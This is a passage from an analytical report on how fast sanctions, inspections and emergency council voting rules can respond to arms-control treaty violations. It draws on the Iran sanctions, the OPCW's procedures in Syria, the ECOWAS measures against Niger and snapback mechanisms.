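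Some cases that would count in favour of sanctions are missing because they left no date to record. A government may have given up a planned violation because it feared sanctions, or corrected a breach after a private warning. Such cases would help show whether the threat of sanctions deters violations, but they do not shorten the time a council needs to agree on sanctions once a government has decided to go ahead.

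## How long sanctions take to change a violator's conduct

After a council votes for sanctions, the response time still includes implementing them and waiting for them to change the violator's conduct. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, and the European Union took almost four months to adopt the regulation that bound European companies. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief almost seven years after the vote.

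### From the vote to the target's decision

A Security Council resolution binds governments, but in most countries banks and exporters can lawfully keep dealing with the target until their government puts the resolution into national law. EU governments usually do this by agreeing on a common decision and then adopting a regulation that binds companies throughout the Union. The table gives the delays for some of the sanctions on Iran.

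| Starting point | Later step | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1737, 23 December 2006 | EU common decision, 27 February 2007 | 66 days |
| Resolution 1737, 23 December 2006 | EU regulation, 19 April 2007 | 117 days |
| Resolution 1929, 9 June 2010 | EU adds the new UN names to its existing regulation, 18 June 2010 | 9 days |
| Resolution 1929, 9 June 2010 | New EU regulation with wider measures, 25 October 2010 | 138 days |
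| EU agreement on an oil embargo, 23 January 2012 | Grace period for existing contracts ends, 1 July 2012 | 160 days |
| EU bans financial messaging for listed Iranian banks, 15 March 2012 | SWIFT disconnects the banks, 17 March 2012 | 2 days |

By 2010 the EU already had a regulation on Iran, so it could freeze the assets of newly listed people and companies within nine days. The wider measures took fifteen times as long, partly because EU governments went beyond what the UN required and had to negotiate the additions.

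Asset freezes also depend on lists of names. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects countries to freeze assets within hours of the owner being added to a UN list. Compiling the list is slower, because officials have to find out who owns which company, and any member of the Security Council can block a new name in the sanctions committee. Meanwhile, the target can register a new front company in a few days.

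Banks often stop dealing with a target before the law requires it, because the possible fines outweigh the profit from a few customers. Traders with signed contracts and goods at sea are harder to stop, and governments usually give them a grace period. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, advise against cancelling existing contracts except in extreme situations. The United States cancelled contracts in the early 1980s to obstruct a Soviet gas pipeline, and the American firms and European subsidiaries that lost business turned against the policy. Sparing contracts keeps domestic support for sanctions, but it delayed the sanctions on Iranian oil by more than five months.

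Once trade stops, the target can live off its stocks. If it holds a stock of *S* parts, uses *u* parts a month and still obtains *e* parts a month from smugglers or its own factories, the stock lasts

*S* ÷ (*u* − *e*) months.

Evasion delays an embargo's effect even when it replaces only part of the lost trade. If a state has 600 parts in stock and uses 100 a month, it can continue its work for six months without new supplies. If it can smuggle in 50 a month, it can continue for twelve. If it can smuggle or make all 100, the embargo never stops the work.

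Another government may also help the sanctioned country with trade or aid. The sanctions literature calls such a government a "black knight". Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions episodes with a black knight lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with less than six years for the others. Some of this difference probably arises because a long episode gives a helper more time to appear.

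Finally, the target's government has to decide to give in, and economic damage doesn't guarantee that it will. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) gives several reasons why governments resist. Nationalism makes people willing to endure hardship when they think foreigners are attacking the nation's interests. A modern state can also find substitutes for many lost goods, and even an unpopular regime can often shift the burden onto its opponents. A government also has little reason to concede if it doubts the sanctions will end once it does. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, saw this as a growing problem for the United States, which had become unable to offer meaningful relief to countries that gave up nuclear weapons programmes.

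### How often sanctions succeed, and after how long

Hufbauer and colleagues assembled the best-known collection of sanctions cases. The 2007 edition covers 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. Some had more than one target, aim or phase, so the statistics use 204 observations. The researchers scored each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning states achieved their aim, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. An observation can therefore count as a success if the states only partly achieved their aim and the sanctions contributed modestly.

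By this standard, 70 of the 204 observations (34 percent) were successes. The rate was 51 percent for modest aims, such as freeing a political prisoner, and 31 percent for attempts to weaken a country's military potential, arguably the category closest to arms control. Successful episodes lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4 years. Among attempts to weaken military potential, successes averaged 6.2 years and failures 11.7 years.

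Hufbauer and colleagues conclude that states should impose sanctions at full strength from the start, because gradual pressure gives the target time to find other suppliers and rally its public. The advice is plausible, but the difference in duration is weak evidence for it. A successful episode ends when the target gives in, while a failed one can continue until the sanctioning states lose patience, so failures would tend to last longer even if early pressure made no difference. The averages also include cases where governments tightened sanctions slowly. Still, 4.4 years is more than four times the IAEA's longest conversion time of one year.

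Sanctions also succeeded more often when the target had been on cordial terms with the sanctioning states beforehand, in 46 percent of observations compared with 19 percent when relations had been hostile. Seven of the nine successes against hostile targets also involved military force or the threat of it. If the extreme case of Iraq is left out, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 percent of its national income, about twice as much as failed ones. A council that enforces an arms-control treaty will often face a hostile target, and may need both to impose large economic losses and to threaten military force to make it yield.

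Pape reviewed an earlier edition of the same collection, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted only five of the successes, which gives a success rate of about 4 percent. He attributed 18 of the others to the direct or indirect use of force. In eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concession, six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were indeterminate. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the collection's compilers, disputed his reclassification, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

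Much of the gap arises because Pape asked what sanctions can achieve by themselves, while Hufbauer and colleagues credit them with a share of a result that other pressure helped to produce. Pape's question is more relevant to a council that has no armed force behind it. But his count may be too harsh when sanctions and a military threat both influenced the target, because nobody can observe how the government would have reacted to the sanctions alone.

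Both collections consist mainly of sanctions that governments actually imposed. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data cover 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, including disputes in which a government only threatened sanctions. In many of these cases, the target gave way before the sanctions began. A successful threat avoids the last two stages of the response time, because customs officers and banks have nothing to enforce. But many TIES cases are disputes over tariffs and other commercial matters, and Pape argues that we can learn little from trade disputes about whether sanctions can achieve more ambitious political goals.

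The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of researchers, studied about sixty episodes of UN sanctions since 1991 and rated their effectiveness separately for each purpose. The sanctions were effective in 10 percent of episodes at coercing the target to change its behaviour, in 28 percent at constraining what it could do, and in 27 percent at signalling disapproval. These ratings rest on the researchers' judgement, as do those of Hufbauer and colleagues, but they suggest that the UN has had more success in making forbidden activities harder than in persuading governments to abandon them.

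The newer Global Sanctions Data Base leaves out threats and measures success against the sanctioning governments' officially stated aims. In its first release, which covered 1950 to 2016, the success rate rose until about 1995 and then fell. Some of the fall may come from recent sanctions that had not yet had time to work. The fourth release, in 2025, extends the data to 2023 and includes about 1,500 cases. Economists have mostly used the database to measure lost trade, and they find the largest losses when states ban all trade with the target. A large fall in trade shows that governments and companies have implemented the sanctions, but the target may still refuse to change its conduct for years.

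### Deterred states do not appear in the success rate

Success rates for imposed sanctions leave out governments that never violated a treaty because they feared the penalty. Suppose twenty governments consider building nuclear weapons. Sixteen depend on trade with the states that threaten sanctions, so they drop the idea. The other four go ahead, and none stops when sanctions are imposed. The record will show four sanctions episodes and no successes, although the threat prevented sixteen programmes.

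*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the American political scientist Nicholas Miller, finds that US sanctions since the late 1970s have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have failed to halt programmes already under way. Congress had made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s by writing penalties into law. Miller analysed countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, compiled a new list of US nonproliferation sanctions, and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes in detail. He argues that states that relied on the United States for trade or protection were deterred because they had the most to lose. The states that went ahead were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose from sanctions, which is why imposed sanctions appear to fail so often.

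Nearly a dozen states started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple had done so since, according to a profile of Nicholas Miller of Brown University. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller describes an exception to the rule that sanctions come too late to stop existing programmes. Drawing on US policy toward Pakistan and Taiwan, he argues that a credible threat of sanctions can stop a programme if the state depends on the United States and underestimated the risk of sanctions when it began. The state's government then learns that sanctions are more likely than it had thought, whereas a government that expected them from the beginning has already decided to accept them.

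The fall in new programmes had other possible causes. In *ISSF Roundtable XI-9*, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) generally found the case for sanctions in Miller's later book on the same subject convincing. But one reviewer, Julia Macdonald, pointed out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states coordinate their controls on nuclear goods, also dates from the mid-1970s. She thought it hard to separate the group's effect from that of American sanctions. Andrew Coe objected that Miller had neglected the Soviet Union, which Coe thought had worked with the United States to keep both sides' allies from getting the bomb.

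Miller's finding is also limited as evidence for collective sanctions because the threats he studied came from one powerful state, which could withdraw military protection as well as trade. A treaty council would usually have no such protection to withdraw. His study compares periods and countries in which the threat was more or less believable. It does not test how the speed of a penalty affects deterrence, such as whether a state would fear sanctions after six weeks more than sanctions after a year.

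Some evidence also suggests that sanctions influence later decisions. Hufbauer and colleagues cite a 2007 statistical study by Petrescu, which found that after sanctions were imposed on one side in a military conflict, that country and others in a similar position were somewhat less likely to enter new conflicts for the next five years. A penalty that comes too late to stop one violation could therefore still help prevent the next.

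### Iran, 2010 to 2013

By 2010 Iran looked like one of the isolated regimes that Miller describes. The United States had sanctioned it for most of the time since 1979, so there was little direct trade left to cut. Hufbauer and colleagues wrote in 2007 that Washington had limited remaining economic leverage over Iran, and that attempts by Congress to coerce American allies into joining the sanctions were costly and had "never been effective".

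Over the next few years, the United States put more pressure on Iran through foreign banks. Under a law of July 2010, foreign banks could lose access to the American financial system if they did significant business with listed Iranian banks. A second law, of 31 December 2011, extended this penalty to dealings with Iran's central bank, which handled payments for oil. The penalties for buying oil could begin after 180 days, but a country could get a renewable exemption for its banks by significantly reducing its purchases. China, India, Japan and South Korea, all large buyers, bought less in 2012.

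The European Union agreed in January 2012 to stop buying Iranian oil and to ban European companies from insuring shipments of it. The insurance ban affected countries well beyond Europe because European insurers covered most of the world's tankers. Japan had to pass a law allowing its government to insure tankers carrying Iranian oil. These measures quickly reduced Iran's oil exports, but the number of centrifuges installed in Iran rose at the same time. The table uses US government estimates for oil and IAEA figures for centrifuges.

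| Year | Average oil exports, barrels a day | Centrifuges installed by November |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2.5 million | More than 8,000 |
| 2012 | 1.5 million | About 13,000 |
| 2013 | 1.1 million | About 19,000 |

Iran's currency lost more than half its market value during 2012, and the economy shrank by more than 5 percent that year. From February 2013, US law also pressed Iran's remaining oil customers to hold their payments in local accounts, which Iran could use only for limited purposes, such as buying goods from the same country. In June Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president, after he promised to seek sanctions relief through negotiations. The IAEA reported in November that Iran had installed almost no centrifuges since Rouhani took office in August.

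On 24 November 2013 Iran and six powers signed an interim agreement. Iran promised to stop enriching uranium above 5 percent, dilute or convert its stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent, and leave its existing plants largely as they were. In return, it received limited sanctions relief, including access to some of its frozen oil money. The agreement came three years and five months after Resolution 1929, almost 23 months after the US law on Iran's central bank, and nearly 17 months after the European embargo took full effect.

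The sanctions probably contributed a good deal to the agreement, because their economic effects were large and Rouhani had campaigned on ending them. But the United States also accepted that Iran might keep some enrichment, which it had long opposed, and American and Iranian officials had begun secret talks in Oman in 2012, before Rouhani's election. Israel was also threatening military action. Hufbauer and colleagues would have good reason to count the episode as at least a partial success, though Pape could reasonably doubt that sanctions deserved the credit.

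The same sanctions did little to interrupt the programme. Iran more than doubled its centrifuges while its oil exports fell by more than half. By late 2013, US officials estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months if it decided to. Building the weapon would have taken longer, but sanctions that had taken almost two years to produce an agreement could not have stopped such an attempt in time. The pressure may even have encouraged some of the expansion, since Iran could offer to give up each new centrifuge in the negotiations.

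### Penalties and denial measures

The oil and banking sanctions were mainly penalties that reduced Iran's income, and its government had to decide whether the programme was worth the loss. A denial measure does not depend on such a decision. Pape similarly distinguishes economic sanctions, which aim to coerce a government by harming the whole economy, from a strategic embargo, which withholds critical goods to prevent or delay improvements in an adversary's military capabilities. Falling national income is a sign that a penalty is working, but an embargo should be judged by the pace of the forbidden work.

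A denial measure can interrupt a violation only if the violator still needs outside supplies and will run out of them before it finishes. Faster implementation makes it more likely that supplies will run out in time. Suppose the hypothetical state from the first section, which needs twelve months to build a bomb, needs imported parts until the end. The council votes in about week 19. If governments take twenty weeks to apply the embargo, about as long as the EU needed for its wider measures in 2010, imports stop in week 39, and the state can finish if it has stored thirteen weeks' supply of parts. If governments apply the embargo within two weeks, the state needs 31 weeks' supply, which is much harder to build up unnoticed.

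Governments can act this fast if they already require export licences for the goods in question. Officials can then refuse the next application without waiting for new legislation or a council vote. Export controls on AI chips are denial measures of this kind. Licensing works best when only a few countries make the goods and no good substitute exists.

Iran's nuclear programme shows the limits of cutting off supplies. When the Security Council banned supplies for enrichment in 2006, Iran could already build its basic centrifuge, the IR-1, largely by itself, and this model accounted for most of the growth up to 2013. The ban may have done more to delay advanced models, which need hard-to-obtain carbon fibre and special steel. Iran was testing such models by 2008 but installed them in large numbers at its main plant only in 2013. Sabotage and engineering problems also slowed the programme,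 so the embargo cannot explain the whole delay.

Penalties can interrupt a violation if the violator still has years of work ahead, or if its government misjudged the risk and gives in as soon as the threat becomes credible, as in Miller's exception. In most other cases they are too slow. Even if governments imposed full sanctions on the twelve-month state on the day of the vote, it would have only 33 weeks of work left. Iran held out for more than twice that long after the European embargo took full effect.

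A partial embargo can give penalties more time to take effect. If governments apply one in week 21 and it halves the pace of the violator's work, the remaining 31 weeks of work would take 62, or about fourteen months. That would still have been too short for the sanctions on Iran, where nearly 17 months passed between the full oil embargo and the interim agreement.

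## Emergency councils and their voting rules

A council has little control over how long exporters take to finish their contracts or how long a violator's stockpiles last, but it can control how fast it decides. Some treaties therefore create an emergency council or give an existing body emergency procedures. The rules set in advance how soon members must meet after a complaint, what evidence they need before they act, and how many members it takes to block action.

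A deadline for meeting is easy to agree on but achieves little by itself, because members can meet within a day and then wait months for laboratory results. A low standard of evidence saves more time but lets more false accusations through. The number of members who can stop the action depends on the default, meaning what happens when they cannot agree. Disagreement blocks action if members have to vote for it, but not if it goes ahead unless they vote against it.

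The table compares four bodies by these rules.

| Body | How soon it can meet | Evidence it needs | Who can stop it | Strongest decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Within hours | No fixed standard | One permanent member, or any seven of the fifteen members | Binding sanctions |
| UN General Assembly, emergency special session | Within 24 hours of a request | No fixed standard, but the Security Council must be deadlocked | More than a third of the members voting | Recommended sanctions |
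| IAEA Board of Governors | No deadline | Usually a report from inspectors | Half of the members voting | Finding, referral to the Security Council, loss of technical aid |
| OPCW Executive Council, on a challenge inspection | Within 12 hours, if it wants to stop the inspection | One party's stated concern | 31 of its 41 members | Inspection of the suspected site |

### Bodies that must vote to act

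If any member of the Security Council asks for a meeting, the Council's president must call one. On 25 June 1950 the Council met within hours of the news that North Korea had invaded South Korea and told North Korea to withdraw. The Soviet Union could have vetoed the resolution, but it was boycotting the Council in a dispute over which government should represent China.

A permanent member cannot keep the others from discussing its conduct. Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019) explains that the agenda is a procedural matter, which needs nine votes and cannot be vetoed. A permanent member can still veto sanctions, and the veto matters more often than the count of recorded vetoes suggests, because governments usually drop a draft once a permanent member has threatened to veto it.

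The Soviet Union returned in August 1950 and blocked further decisions on Korea. In November the General Assembly responded with its Uniting for Peace resolution, which lets the Assembly take up a threat to the peace when a veto prevents the Security Council from acting. If the Assembly is not in session, it can hold an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request from nine Council members or a majority of UN members. The Council's vote to call the session is procedural, so the state that caused the deadlock cannot veto it.

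Britain and France were the first to lose such a vote. On 30 October 1956 they vetoed calls for a ceasefire after Israel invaded Egypt by secret arrangement with them. The next day the Council called an emergency session of the Assembly over their objections, and in the early hours of 2 November the Assembly urged a ceasefire. Britain accepted one on 6 November, under heavy financial pressure from the United States. In 2022 the Council called a session two days after Russia vetoed the resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. The Assembly met the following day and condemned the invasion on 2 March by 141 votes to 5, but did not recommend sanctions.

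The Assembly has recommended sanctions in other cases, with mixed results. It found on 1 February 1951 that China had committed aggression in Korea, but took until 18 May to recommend an embargo on arms and oil. In 1962 it asked UN members to stop trading with South Africa because of apartheid. South Africa's main trading partners, which had voted against the resolution, continued to trade with it. An emergency session can therefore show within days how many governments object to a violation, but it cannot force them to stop trading with the violator.

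No member of the IAEA's Board of Governors has a veto. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that 13 of the Board's 35 seats are reserved for states with advanced nuclear technology, while the agency's General Conference elects the other 22. The Board can make a finding by a simple majority of those voting. It held a special meeting a week after Russia invaded Ukraine and passed a resolution deploring Russia's actions at Ukrainian nuclear sites. Only Russia and China voted against it.

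The Board's main emergency tool is the special inspection. The agency can request one without showing that the state has cheated, if the state's own information and the results of routine visits are not enough for the agency to do its work. Inspectors need the state's agreement to visit places outside the sites normally open to them, but if the state refuses, the Board can declare access "essential and urgent" and demand it without delay. North Korea defied such a demand in 1993, and the agency did not request another special inspection from an unwilling state in the next thirty years. It did not request one in Syria after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in September 2007, and the Board did not find Syria in non-compliance until June 2011.

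### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further, because its parties give up the right to refuse inspections. Article IX lets any party request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, declared or not, and Part X of the convention's Verification Annex sets the deadlines. As the OPCW (2025) reminded its members, its staff cannot start an investigation, so a state has to make the request.

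The requesting state must describe its concern, name the rules it thinks the other state has broken, and supply the information behind its suspicion, but it does not have to prove a violation. It can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors arrive, as long as the inspected state receives it at least 12 hours ahead. The table gives the latest time for each later step if the inspectors arrive after the minimum 12 hours' notice.

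| Hours after the request | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The requesting state writes to the Executive Council and the Director-General |
| 1 | The Director-General acknowledges the request |
| 12 | The Council's time to stop the inspection runs out, and the inspectors land |
| 24 | The inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 | It accepts the requested perimeter or proposes a wider one |
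| 48 | The inspectors reach the perimeter |
| 120 | The inspectors get access to the site |
| 204 | The inspection ends, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it |

The inspectors must hand in a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office. The Council could therefore read it less than two weeks after the request, and the final report about four weeks later.

A guilty state has at least 12 hours' warning and another 12 before it must begin to record traffic, so it could use that full day to move munitions or documents away without leaving a record. Removing a production line and every chemical trace of it would take much longer. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can take air and soil samples just outside it and check departing vehicles, though not private cars. Inside, the state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by covering equipment or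 limiting the inspectors to a random selection of rooms, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is hiding nothing forbidden.

In practice, inspectors would probably arrive later than hour 12. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), 51 of the 193 parties had still not told the organisation which airport or border crossing inspectors should use, and 20 had not provided usable information on visas. The OPCW warned that such gaps could seriously affect its ability to respond promptly.

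### A default in favour of inspection

The Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only if, within 12 hours, three quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. That means 31 of the 41 members. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may take part, so if both are on the Council, opponents of the inspection need 31 of the other 39 votes. The Council can continue discussing the case afterward, but this must not delay the inspectors.

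A member that abstains, stays away or cannot get instructions in time therefore helps the inspection go ahead. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, has the opposite default. Its 51-member Executive Council would have 96 hours to consider a request, and the inspection could go ahead only with at least 30 votes in favour. Any 22 members could therefore prevent it by abstaining or staying away, whereas blocking an inspection in the OPCW's Council takes 31 votes against it.

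The difference matters most when evidence is uncertain, because many governments would rather abstain than accuse another state. A default in favour of inspection is reasonable as long as a mistaken inspection does little harm. An innocent state must host foreign inspectors for several days and may lose some commercial or military secrets. A month's delay may allow a guilty state to remove the evidence.

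Once the inspectors have reported, the process no longer moves forward by default. The Executive Council has to decide whether the state broke the convention, and important decisions need two thirds of all its members, or 28 votes. If it recommends penalties, the Conference of all parties must also vote. The convention can bring inspectors to a suspected site within days, but it has no deadline for punishing a violator. This protects innocent states from a hasty penalty but leaves the decision stage almost as slow as before.

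No party had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the convention entered into force. States have preferred milder procedures, such as asking the Council under Article IX to obtain an explanation from another party, which must answer within ten days. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom made such a request on 5 March 2026, and Russia answered on 13 March, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (November 2026), the British government accused Russia of using riot control agents in Ukraine and asked other parties to support an OPCW investigation to identify those responsible.

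Governments have probably avoided requesting inspections for several reasons. The accuser may have to reveal how it obtained its information. If inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim that they have cleared it, even if it moved the evidence beforehand. The suspect can also retaliate by requesting an inspection of a sensitive site in the accuser's country. The procedure may still deter some violations, but nobody can show that it has, and after almost thirty years without a request, a government may well discount the risk of an inspection.

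### Syria, 2013 to 2021

Syria tested both the Security Council and the OPCW. On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it was a party to the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons. The United States prepared to bomb Syria. On 14 September, American and Russian diplomats agreed on a plan for Syria's chemical disarmament, and Syria joined the convention the same day. The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) recounts that the deal averted the air strikes.

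The OPCW's Executive Council adopted a schedule for Syria's chemical disarmament on 27 September, 37 days after the attack. The Security Council made it binding the same day in Resolution 2118. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and that all the declared chemicals removed from the country in 2014 were later destroyed. Voting rules had little to do with this speed, because the United States and Russia had already settled the main terms and both councils approved them without opposition.

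Resolution 2118 also threatened measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter if Syria failed to comply or anyone there used chemical weapons. But the Security Council could impose them only after another vote, which was open to a veto.

Reports of chlorine attacks began in the spring of 2014. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission that had no mandate to say who was responsible (International Peace Institute, 2017). In August 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW team to name the perpetrators. In 2016 the team blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack. Western governments then proposed sanctions on Syria, but Russia and China vetoed them on 28 February 2017.

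Five weeks later, a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. In October and November Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the joint team's mandate, which then ended. In April 2018, after another attack, in Douma, Russia vetoed a proposal for a new team. Security Council Report counts twelve Russian vetoes on Syria from 2011 to 2018, six of them cast with China.

The OPCW then took over attribution. No state has a veto in its Conference, where members voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the organisation's own staff identify perpetrators. The new team's first report, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind those attacks. Syria did not comply, and on 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend some of the country's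 rights.

The penalty came seven years after the first attack that the joint team attributed to Syrian forces, and four years after the attacks in the 2020 report. Majority voting broke the deadlock over attribution, but the new team needed almost two years to produce its first report, and member states took another year to agree on a penalty. In contrast, the United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, and it joined Britain and France in air strikes a week after the attack on Douma.

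The penalty was also mild. Syria lost its vote and the right to hold office in the OPCW, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. AP (2026) reports that the OPCW had never before imposed such a sanction on a member. The Assad government had claimed it kept chemical weapons at 26 locations, but the OPCW came to suspect about 100 more. Cooperation improved only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). The change of government explains this progress much better than the suspension does.

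The disarmament of 2013 achieved far more, although Syria kept part of its arsenal. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) is one of the monthly reports still required by the September 2013 decision. Syria gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals when the United States and Russia agreed and the United States was threatening to attack. Without such agreement, the OPCW could still collect evidence and pass judgement, but it had no penalty that the Assad government needed to fear.

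### Niger, 2023 to 2024

West African governments faced fewer procedural obstacles when soldiers overthrew the president of Niger, Mohamed Bazoum, on 26 July 2023. Four days later, leaders of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) closed their borders with Niger, stopped trade and financial transactions, and froze its government's assets in the region's central banks. They also threatened to use force if the soldiers did not restore Bazoum within a week. Nigeria cut off its electricity exports to Niger, which relied on them for most of its supply.

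ECOWAS could act quickly for three reasons. A coup is easy to see, so ECOWAS leaders needed no inspectors. Members had already agreed in a 2001 protocol to reject governments that took power unconstitutionally, and had listed possible penalties. Mali, Guinea and Burkina Faso, the states most likely to object, could not vote because ECOWAS had suspended them after their own coups.

ECOWAS showed that a regional body could agree on severe sanctions in four days, but the sanctions failed to reverse the coup. ECOWAS did not carry out its threat of force. Its rules had shut three objecting governments out of the vote, and two of them, Mali and Burkina Faso, supported the new rulers in Niger. On 28 January 2024 Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced that they were leaving ECOWAS. On 24 February, after just under seven months, the remaining members lifted most of the sanctions, citing humanitarian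 reasons, although Bazoum was still a prisoner.

### Outvoting a great power

Many reform proposals would replace the Security Council with a smaller council or one that decides by majority. A smaller council alone would probably save little time. According to Security Council Report, the United States, Britain or France typically drafts a text, agrees on it with the other two, and then negotiates with China and Russia. The ten elected members often receive the text only shortly before the vote, so removing them would not speed up the slowest negotiation, which is among the permanent members.

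Removing the veto would make more difference. Suppose each of fifteen members independently has a 70 percent chance of supporting a measure. At least nine will support it about 87 percent of the time, but the chance that all five permanent members will support it is only 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. Real votes are not independent, because allies tend to vote together, and permanent members can let a resolution pass by abstaining. The calculation still shows how much giving a few members a veto can reduce the chance of action, even when support is broad.

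The usual objection is that a great power will refuse to join a body that can outvote it, or will join and then disobey it. The great powers made the veto a condition for creating the UN, and all five permanent members would have to ratify any change to the veto. In February 1933 the Assembly of the League of Nations voted 42 to 1 to adopt a report against Japan's conquest of Manchuria. Japan cast the only opposing vote and gave notice the next month that it was leaving the League. Moscow and Washington also each kept a veto in their treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, because the commissions that oversaw these treaties decided by consensus, as Wasil and colleagues note.

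The United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, although its members can outvote any of them. They could accept this partly because the convention's penalties are mild. Even so, a law that Congress passed in 1998 allows the US president to refuse a challenge inspection on American soil for reasons of national security, an exception the convention does not contain.

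The World Trade Organization had an even stronger default. Its members had to accept a ruling in a trade dispute unless all of them, including the winner, voted to reject it. The United States joined on these terms in 1995 but came to believe that the appeal judges were exceeding their authority. New judges needed every member's consent, so the United States blocked appointments until, in December 2019, the appeals body could no longer hear cases. The system had worked for more than twenty years, and the United States, despite its power, had obeyed many rulings against it. But the penalties were limited to the size of the damage, and the United States was still able to disable the system.

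Great powers have thus accepted majority decisions on inspections and limited penalties, but examples of one letting a majority impose heavy economic sanctions on it are much harder to find. As a compromise, a treaty could reserve seats for great powers and let them block a decision only if at least two of them object. In the example above, the chance that at least four of the five will support a measure is about 53 percent. Under such a rule, Russia alone could not have ended the joint investigation in Syria in 2017, since China abstained on all three attempts to extend it. Russia and China together could still have blocked the sanctions, and they might have coordinated more closely if the rules had required it.

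Another way to meet the objection is to ask for the great power's consent earlier. When it signs the treaty, it can agree that a certain event will lead to a certain measure, so the council does not need its vote in the crisis. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention consented to challenge inspections in this way. Governments may agree more readily at that stage because they do not yet know whether they will be the accuser, the suspect or the suspect's ally.

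The same method could apply to a limited sanction. Suppose a state keeps inspectors out of a suspected site for more than five days. All parties might then have to stop selling that state a short list of goods for 60 days, unless three quarters of the council voted against the ban. The inspectors can establish that they were refused access without deciding whether the state is building a weapon. An innocent state would lose certain imports for two months, and it could avoid that by opening the site. Longer or harsher sanctions would still need an ordinary vote.

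This works only if the parties can define the event precisely. Since the 1990s, several groups of states have asked the permanent members to promise not to use their veto in cases of mass atrocity. By January 2019, 119 states had endorsed one such code of conduct, but France and Britain were the only permanent members among them, and neither had cast a veto since 1989. Even a government that made the promise could argue that a particular massacre did not qualify, whereas it would have less room to dispute that a deadline for access had been missed.

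A great power that consented in advance could still break its promise, and no voting rule can prevent that. But the other parties could apply the measure at once, without waiting for its approval. To end its obligation lawfully, the great power would have to leave the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice for withdrawal. With the same notice period, a 60-day export ban would expire before the withdrawal took effect.

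## Sanctions that return without a vote

Automatic sanctions take effect after a defined event or complaint, without a council vote. Most examples are sanctions that a council imposed, suspended in return for better behaviour, and can later bring back. Because the list of banned goods already exists, governments can restore these sanctions faster than they could negotiate new ones.

The best-known example is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. In 2025 Britain, France and Germany used it to restore UN sanctions in a month, over the objections of Russia and China. But Iran had first exceeded the deal's limits more than six years earlier, and a year after the sanctions returned, Russia and China still treated them as void.

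### Degrees of automaticity

How automatic a sanction is depends on who can still prevent it.

| What brings the sanctions into force | Who can still prevent it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new vote, which the council has threatened to hold | Any member with a veto | UN threat to cut North Korea's oil supplies, 2017 |
| A report by a named official | The official, or a council vote within a few days | Suspended sanctions on Yugoslavia, 1995 |
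| One party's complaint, unless the council objects in time | A council majority, if no permanent member vetoes its decision | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |
| An event defined in law, with no council involved | The government that applies the law | US law on nuclear tests, 1994 |

A threat to vote again on sanctions is the weakest arrangement because it doesn't commit any country to vote for them. China and Russia vetoed sanctions on Syria in 2017 and oil restrictions on North Korea in 2022, although the Security Council had threatened both.

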